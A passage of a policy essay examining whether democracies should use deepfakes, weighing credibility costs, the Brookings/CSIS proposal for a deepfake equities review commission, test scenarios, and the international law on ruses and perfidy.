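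This is good evidence that exposing one deception can change how people behave in other matters. But the doubt spread from a fake vaccination campaign to vaccines and then to other medicine, which are much more closely related than a fake general and a flu vaccine. The people who lost trust were Pakistanis, not citizens of the country that ran the operation, and Taliban propaganda had amplified the news. Schiff and colleagues found little sign of wider damage in their experiments. Participants trusted the media no less when a politician falsely called a story fake than when the politician said nothing. They trusted the media slightly less after a false denial than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the media were right.

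The danger is more concrete for evidence of atrocities. On the podcast, Daniel Byman saw some value in a deepfake that illustrates a real atrocity, if the government labels it as artificial. But he acknowledged that even a little falsehood could discredit genuine images that reporters and local people risked their lives to obtain.

Something close to this happened at Evin. The strike was real, and Iranian authorities said it killed 80 people. Human rights organisations condemned it as a serious violation of the laws of war, so genuine footage could matter as evidence. The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that Citizen Lab found on X appeared one minute after the deepfake. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the real footage could have pointed to the deepfake, though Citizen Lab does not report that anyone did.

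### Would democracies lose more than autocracies?

The Brookings report expects democracies to lose more credibility than autocracies, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the two. Americans are also not especially trusting to begin with. In four of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of those who saw a scandal followed by silence said they trusted the media. Trust this low may not fall much further, but losing more of it could also do greater harm to a government that has little left.

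A better reason to expect a difference is that a democracy's own press is more likely to expose it. Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people for its investigation, including current and former US officials and military contractors. Reporters in China or Russia would struggle to do the same.

The openness that makes a democracy's deception more likely to be exposed can also help end it. The Biden White House banned the anti-vaccine campaign in spring 2021, three years before the public heard about it, and the Pentagon later told the Philippine government that it had greatly improved its oversight. Nobody has measured whether such corrections win back trust.

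### Would the gain be worth it?

A government might accept some loss of credibility if deepfakes reliably achieved something important, but so far there is little sign that they do. No crowd came to free the prisoners at Evin. Most of the posts calling for people to free them attracted almost no attention, although one with a partly AI-generated video drew 46,000 views. Byman and colleagues had warned in the Brookings report that deepfakes would often fail and even successful ones would rarely solve a policy problem.

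The anti-vaccine campaign had a vague goal from the start. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer who worked on it told Reuters. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but the Pentagon went ahead. The critics have a much stronger argument here, since the campaign put civilians' health at risk for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated.

The critics' argument is strongest against public campaigns like these, because they need a large audience. It is weaker against a deepfake meant for very few people.

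### A fake video for one viewer

Byman and colleagues suggest that a democracy might want to consider using a deepfake against Vladimir Putin if he were about to invade a neighbour and the danger were grave. An intelligence agency would make a video in which one of his generals speaks disloyally about him, and plant it where only Putin and his closest aides would find it.

The video avoids the usual objection about public harm because it never appears on the internet, where it could mislead citizens at home or confuse journalists. Byman pointed out on the podcast that the leader also has reason to keep quiet, since he would not want anyone to know that his generals were disloyal.

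The plan could go wrong even if it stays secret. The agency needs very good intelligence to plant the video where the leader will find it believable. If he believes it, he may purge his officers or invade sooner, and the innocent general may die.

The objection about public harm applies again if the deception is exposed. Byman imagined an official who wants credit or a bigger budget for the agency and boasts six months later, "Here's how we fooled Putin." He also cited Subrahmanian's point that better software might reveal the fake within a year or two, even if nobody talks. In this case the adversary would have the file, so its analysts might well be the first to find out. They could then publish the video as proof of American deception, and their government could dismiss genuine recordings of its generals as fakes too.

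The damage would probably be smaller than from a deepfake broadcast to the public, because the government would not have lied to its own citizens. But they would still have learned that it secretly makes convincing fakes, and would find it easier to doubt its next genuine recording. An agency that proposes such a video should therefore have to show that it would be worth making even if newspapers reported it a year later.

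## How would a government decide whether to use a deepfake?

Officials who want to use a deepfake will often be short of time. In the podcast discussion with Lostri and colleagues, V.S. Subrahmanian said he worried that people with 24 or 48 hours to complete a mission might use a deepfake without thinking through its wider effects. He and his co-authors want officials from other agencies to review a proposed deepfake before anyone uses it. They modeled this review on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses for newly found software flaws.

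### The model from cybersecurity

When a US agency finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, it has two main choices. It can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw and protect everyone who uses the software. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. In *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, Byman and colleagues imagine that someone at the FBI has found such a flaw in Microsoft Word. The process would then run as follows:

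1. The FBI notifies the secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) usually runs.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies its contacts at the 10 participating agencies.
3. Any agency that wants to exploit the flaw can claim an "equity", or stake, in it.
4. If the agencies disagree, they discuss the case and look for a consensus.
5. If they find none, they take a majority vote. An agency in the minority can appeal to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

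Suppose the NSA wants to use a flaw in Microsoft Word against an Iranian drone development site. The Pentagon also uses Word, and if Iran noticed the break-in, it could use the same flaw against the Pentagon. The agencies might therefore decide to tell Microsoft. They might keep the flaw secret if the target were the Revolutionary Guard's internal network and there was intelligence about imminent attacks. They can also compromise by exploiting a flaw for a limited time before disclosing it.

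Byman and colleagues call the process "murky" because most of what outsiders know about it comes from a document released in 2017. The process also rests on presidential policy, and FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an advocate of reform who warned that any administration could change the rules "with the stroke of a pen". A deepfake review set up the same way would be just as easy to weaken.

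The comparison with software flaws fails in several ways, most of which the Brookings report acknowledges. A flaw already exists when an agency finds it, and it is dangerous even if the agency does nothing, because someone else may find it. A deepfake can't hurt anyone unless the agency makes it, so officials who say no give up only its possible benefits.

Companies would react differently too. Microsoft would welcome a warning about a flaw in Word, but a social media company might discover that it was hosting the government's deepfake and take it down. Almost anyone can retaliate with a deepfake, including people who can't program. A deepfake can also deceive the government's own citizens.

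Byman and his co-authors wanted a wider range of people involved in the decision. Treasury officials might consider the effect on the financial system, and Commerce officials would anticipate how social media companies would respond. Pollsters with security clearances might estimate the public's reaction.

### Five scenarios and six experts

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian developed the idea in their March 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Byman and colleagues wrote five scenarios in which a democratic government might be tempted to use or support a deepfake:

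- **Election:** After a disputed election, intelligence agencies want to discredit a hostile ruler with fakes in which he takes a payoff and laughs at the deaths of protesters.
- **Genocide:** A ruler is planning to massacre a minority. A fake of him boasting about his thefts and insulting the majority might help his intelligence chief overthrow him.
- **Invasion:** A country is about to attack its neighbour and is preparing fake videos to justify the attack. A Western government considers a fake of its own.
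- **Stock market:** Hackers crash a company's shares with a deepfake of its owner. The government considers answering with a fake in which a known critic of the company vouches for its technology.
- **Theft of designs:** A drug company fills its network with convincing but useless designs, so that thieves waste time and money on them.

They discussed these with a retired US general, a retired head of a US intelligence agency, a retired general from Asia, a senior technology executive, a former senior White House lawyer and an expert on disinformation at a European think tank. All six were deeply concerned about governments using deepfakes. They agreed that a government should never use them to try to influence its own population, and that it should not help private companies or individuals deceive the public, which rules out the stock market scenario.

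The six agreed less about when a deepfake might be justified. Subrahmanian said on the podcast that one of them opposed nearly all use, while the others wanted rules rather than a ban. The technology executive favoured "no first use" but would let a country that had been attacked flood the internet with deepfakes in reply. The White House lawyer preferred to discredit an enemy's fake quickly and disrupt its makers with cyber operations.

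They also disagreed about who should decide. A retired American military leader thought any deepfake of a national leader would need the president's approval. The lawyer thought that if the president had already authorised a covert operation, the CIA alone could decide whether to use deepfakes in it.

Five of the six supported the fake drug designs, but we can learn little about governments from this. Lostri pointed out on the podcast that a company hiding fakes on its own network would not need the government's review.

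Byman and colleagues interviewed six people, which is enough to find good arguments but too few to show what experts in general believe. They don't explain how they chose the six, and they describe none of them as a journalist or human rights advocate. They write that the interviewees "largely agreed" on three acceptable uses: meeting an immediate threat, answering another government's deepfake, and educating the public. Their quotations support a narrower agreement, since they identify only one or two supporters of each use.

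### Seven questions and a commission

From the interviews, the authors drew seven questions for any government considering a deepfake:

1. Will it work, and could the government achieve the same thing without deception?
2. Who will see it, and how many people?
3. Could it harm innocent civilians?
4. Does it comply with international law?
5. Whom does it show, and how prominent is that person?
6. What is it for? Protecting citizens from immediate harm is a stronger reason than a lesser policy goal.
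7. Could someone trace it back to the government, and what would happen then?

A "deepfake equities commission" would consider the answers. An official from the National Security Council would chair it. The Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the director of national intelligence's office would each send one member. Under the Brookings proposal, the commission would probably also include someone from civil society with a security clearance, to represent the public interest. The agency that wanted the deepfake would have to describe its likely effects, including the damage if the agency's role became known. The president would have to approve any recommendation to go ahead, but could delegate this to the secretary of defense during a war.

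The most important change since 2023 is the 2024 paper's explicit presumption that governments should not use deepfakes. This puts the burden of proof on the agency proposing one, although the authors do not say how strong its case would have to be. The original recommendation was for a process to decide when a deepfake's benefits outweighed its risks. By May 2023 the authors were writing that democracies should "rarely" use deepfakes, and that the process should require either consensus or high-level approval.

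Two months later, in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman and colleagues described a slightly looser version in which the group itself decides whether to go ahead. They do not mention the president. They also write that the group's members "will likely" presume against deepfakes, which is a prediction rather than a rule. The article is much shorter than the paper, so they may have left out detail, but a government that followed the article could end up with a much weaker check.

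### Testing the invasion scenario

In the invasion scenario, Country R is preparing fake videos in which its neighbour's troops fire first. The Western government's fake would show R's leader boasting that he makes such videos and that his people are easy to fool. The government hopes to discredit R's videos before they appear and to make the leader less popular. The authors discuss parts of this case but do not say whether the government should go ahead.

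The video probably would not work, because the leader would correctly call it a fake. The government also has an honest alternative, which is to publish its evidence of R's plan, although that might reveal how it found out.

The video would need an enormous audience, but the White House lawyer's advice about deepfakes with "lots of eyeballs" was "don't go there". If it led to protests, R's police might kill people. The leader might lash out at his neighbour or at the country behind the video. Because the video shows a head of state, it would need to meet the strictest standard for approval.

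The purpose seems better, since an invasion is an immediate threat. But the people in danger live in the neighbouring country, not in the one making the deepfake. R has not released its own fakes yet, so the video isn't really a response in kind, and the Western government would be breaking the technology executive's rule against first use.

The worst problem would arise if someone traced the video to its source. R's leader could then truthfully say that the West had faked a video to accuse him of faking videos. People would have good reason to doubt any genuine evidence against him when his neighbour most needed them to believe it.

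The proposal should therefore fail, regardless of the legal advice. But the seven questions do not guarantee that result, because the report gives no rule for weighing them against one another. An official who thought the video had a real chance of stopping a war could acknowledge all these problems and still recommend it.

### What the law forbids

The proposal is stronger on the legal question. Outside war, two principles matter most. One is sovereignty, which protects a state's territory and governmental functions, such as elections and national security, from outside interference. But some governments regard sovereignty as a background principle rather than a rule that a state can break.

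The narrower rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters that each state is free to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Lawyers do not agree on what counts as coercion, but one common definition is making a state do something it would not otherwise do.

The CSIS paper argues that R would probably have no case under either principle, because the video looks like ordinary propaganda. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, think a state breaks the rule if it intends its actions to coerce another state indirectly. The paper assumes that the Western government has no such intention, but a government trying to prevent an invasion presumably does want to change R's decision. Its best answer is that the UN Charter already forbids R to invade, so R is not free to decide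 the matter.

US law may not be much of an obstacle either. Linna said on the podcast that he wasn't sure it did much to prohibit deepfakes aimed at other countries. In *Deepfakes and Deception*, Tramazzo (2023) argues that deepfakes supporting a military campaign probably fall outside the covert action statute, because Congress has classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities.

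In war, the main distinction is between a ruse and perfidy. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) explains the rule in Article 37 of the 1977 protocol to those conventions. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war. A fake video of soldiers surrendering would be perfidy if those soldiers used it to ambush the enemy, and so would a fake medical evacuation used in the same way. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation if they do not abuse this trust or break another rule.

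Akkuş also argues that a fake order from an enemy commander could be perfidy if obeying it gets troops killed or captured. This is hard to reconcile with Article 37, because soldiers who obey a false order are not relying on any legal protection. The CSIS paper notes that the Tallinn Manual lists bogus enemy orders among lawful ruses, which seems the better reading. A government using a lawful ruse must still take constant care to spare civilians. A fake order sent privately to one unit is easier to reconcile with that duty than a broadcast that frightens families into fleeing by road.

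### Objections to a review

Lostri objected that a committee might take too long to deal with a crisis. Byman conceded that the first cases might take weeks or months, but he expected members to then compare each new proposal with ones they had already decided and discuss only the differences. Subrahmanian noted that the software process has deadlines for each step, but that officials facing a genocide might have less time.

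Some military officers would find even that too slow. Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) opens with an imagined operator who has waited more than 72 hours for permission to publish truthful material, while an enemy deepfake gets three million views. The article calls for staff to act freely within set limits and for commanders to treat inaction as riskier than imperfect action. That may be sensible for true statements, but for deepfakes it would reverse the presumption that Byman and his co-authors want. Some delay is useful if officials in a hurry are the main danger.

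Lostri also asked why deepfakes should have their own process when governments can deceive people in many other ways. Byman agreed that a review could cover all deliberate disinformation. He and his co-authors had focused on deepfakes because they were new, powerful and especially likely to affect Americans' faith in their government.

This answer is not very convincing. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines relied on fake accounts and slogans, so a review limited to deepfakes would probably have missed it. An agency could also avoid the review by choosing a cruder kind of deception. It would make more sense to review any secret effort to deceive a foreign public, and to give realistic fakes of real people extra scrutiny.

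The report has no good answer yet for who should speak for public trust. Byman said it was easy to see who should assess the enemy or the law, but he did not know who in government was responsible for the public's faith in what it is told. When the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw, the Pentagon has a selfish reason to argue for disclosure, because its own computers are at risk. No department has such a direct reason to object to a deepfake.

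The proposed civil-society member is meant to fill this gap. But security officials would outnumber this person, who could not discuss secret proposals in public. The report does not say who would choose the member, and Byman acknowledged that the idea had its own difficulties.

### Would a review restrain deepfakes or make them routine?

Byman compared the way a review would speed up to what happened with the targeted killing of terrorist leaders. Such killings received the most senior attention at first, he said, but became "for better or worse, a more routinized bureaucratic procedure", although controversial strikes still went to higher officials. This helps to answer the objection about speed, but it should worry anyone who hopes that a review will keep deepfakes rare, because officials who can point to an earlier approval will find the next one easier to justify.

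The CSIS paper also allows that, if deepfakes became common, the government might approve whole categories in advance. For some uses this would be reasonable. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan for AI personalities that mimic real people to fool enemy AI. Decoy phones deceive the enemy without communicating anything to the public, so the president hardly needs to approve each one. Approving a category such as "hostile foreign leaders" in advance would be far more dangerous.

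But agencies already deceive foreign audiences without such a review. The State Department officials who opposed the anti-vaccine campaign would have had a better chance of stopping it if they had sat on a commission and the president had made the decision.

A review would therefore probably stop some bad proposals, especially in its early years. It would be most likely to keep doing so if the president kept the final decision on any deepfake that depicted a real person or was meant for a mass audience. The Brookings report recommends making the process public even when individual cases are secret. It does not propose publishing the number of approvals and refusals each year, though this would help outsiders see whether the review had become a formality.

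### What governments had adopted by December 2026

There is no known public record of the United States adopting a deepfake review, a code of conduct for its own deepfakes or a ban on using them. It is less clear whether any of its allies have done so. Subrahmanian said many major democracies have a process for software flaws, but neither he nor his co-authors mention an ally with one for deepfakes. They write mainly about the United States, so this omission is weak evidence that no ally has one.

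The nearest American rule covers public affairs, the military's open communication with the press and the public. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires staff to label realistic AI images as photo illustrations. Viewers must be able to tell that an image is not a real photograph even without the label. The rule's stated purpose is to protect the department's credibility, a concern much like the one Byman and his co-authors raise.

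But the rule applies only to public affairs, so it presumably doesn't cover the military's psychological operations. A foreign reader could see a labelled illustration from a press office and an unlabelled fake from another part of the same military, and this rule would forbid neither.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, could have addressed the gap in December 2025. The department's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older name for MISO and ordered a revision of the instruction that governs it, but did not mention deepfakes. A Pentagon office already oversees policy on psychological operations, according to the department's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategic Influence and Information Policy*. This office provides internal oversight, but not the outside views that a commission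 would bring in.

The authors do not appear to have revised their view in any later publication. Byman wrote about deepfakes again in Foreign Policy in March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, in an article reproduced as QOSHE's *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026). The article calls on governments and technology companies to detect, debunk and remove Iran's fakes, but does not discuss whether democracies should make their own or how they should decide.

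One of its examples is still relevant to the CSIS interviews. A fake video showed girls playing just before a real American attack that accidentally hit their school and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. In the interviews, a retired general from outside the United States said that a deepfake could be justified if it was "based on the truth", showed something that was hard to film and helped to prevent something worse. Iran could claim that the school video met all three conditions. A democracy that adopted this exception without also insisting on a clear label would find it hard to object when its enemies used the same exception.
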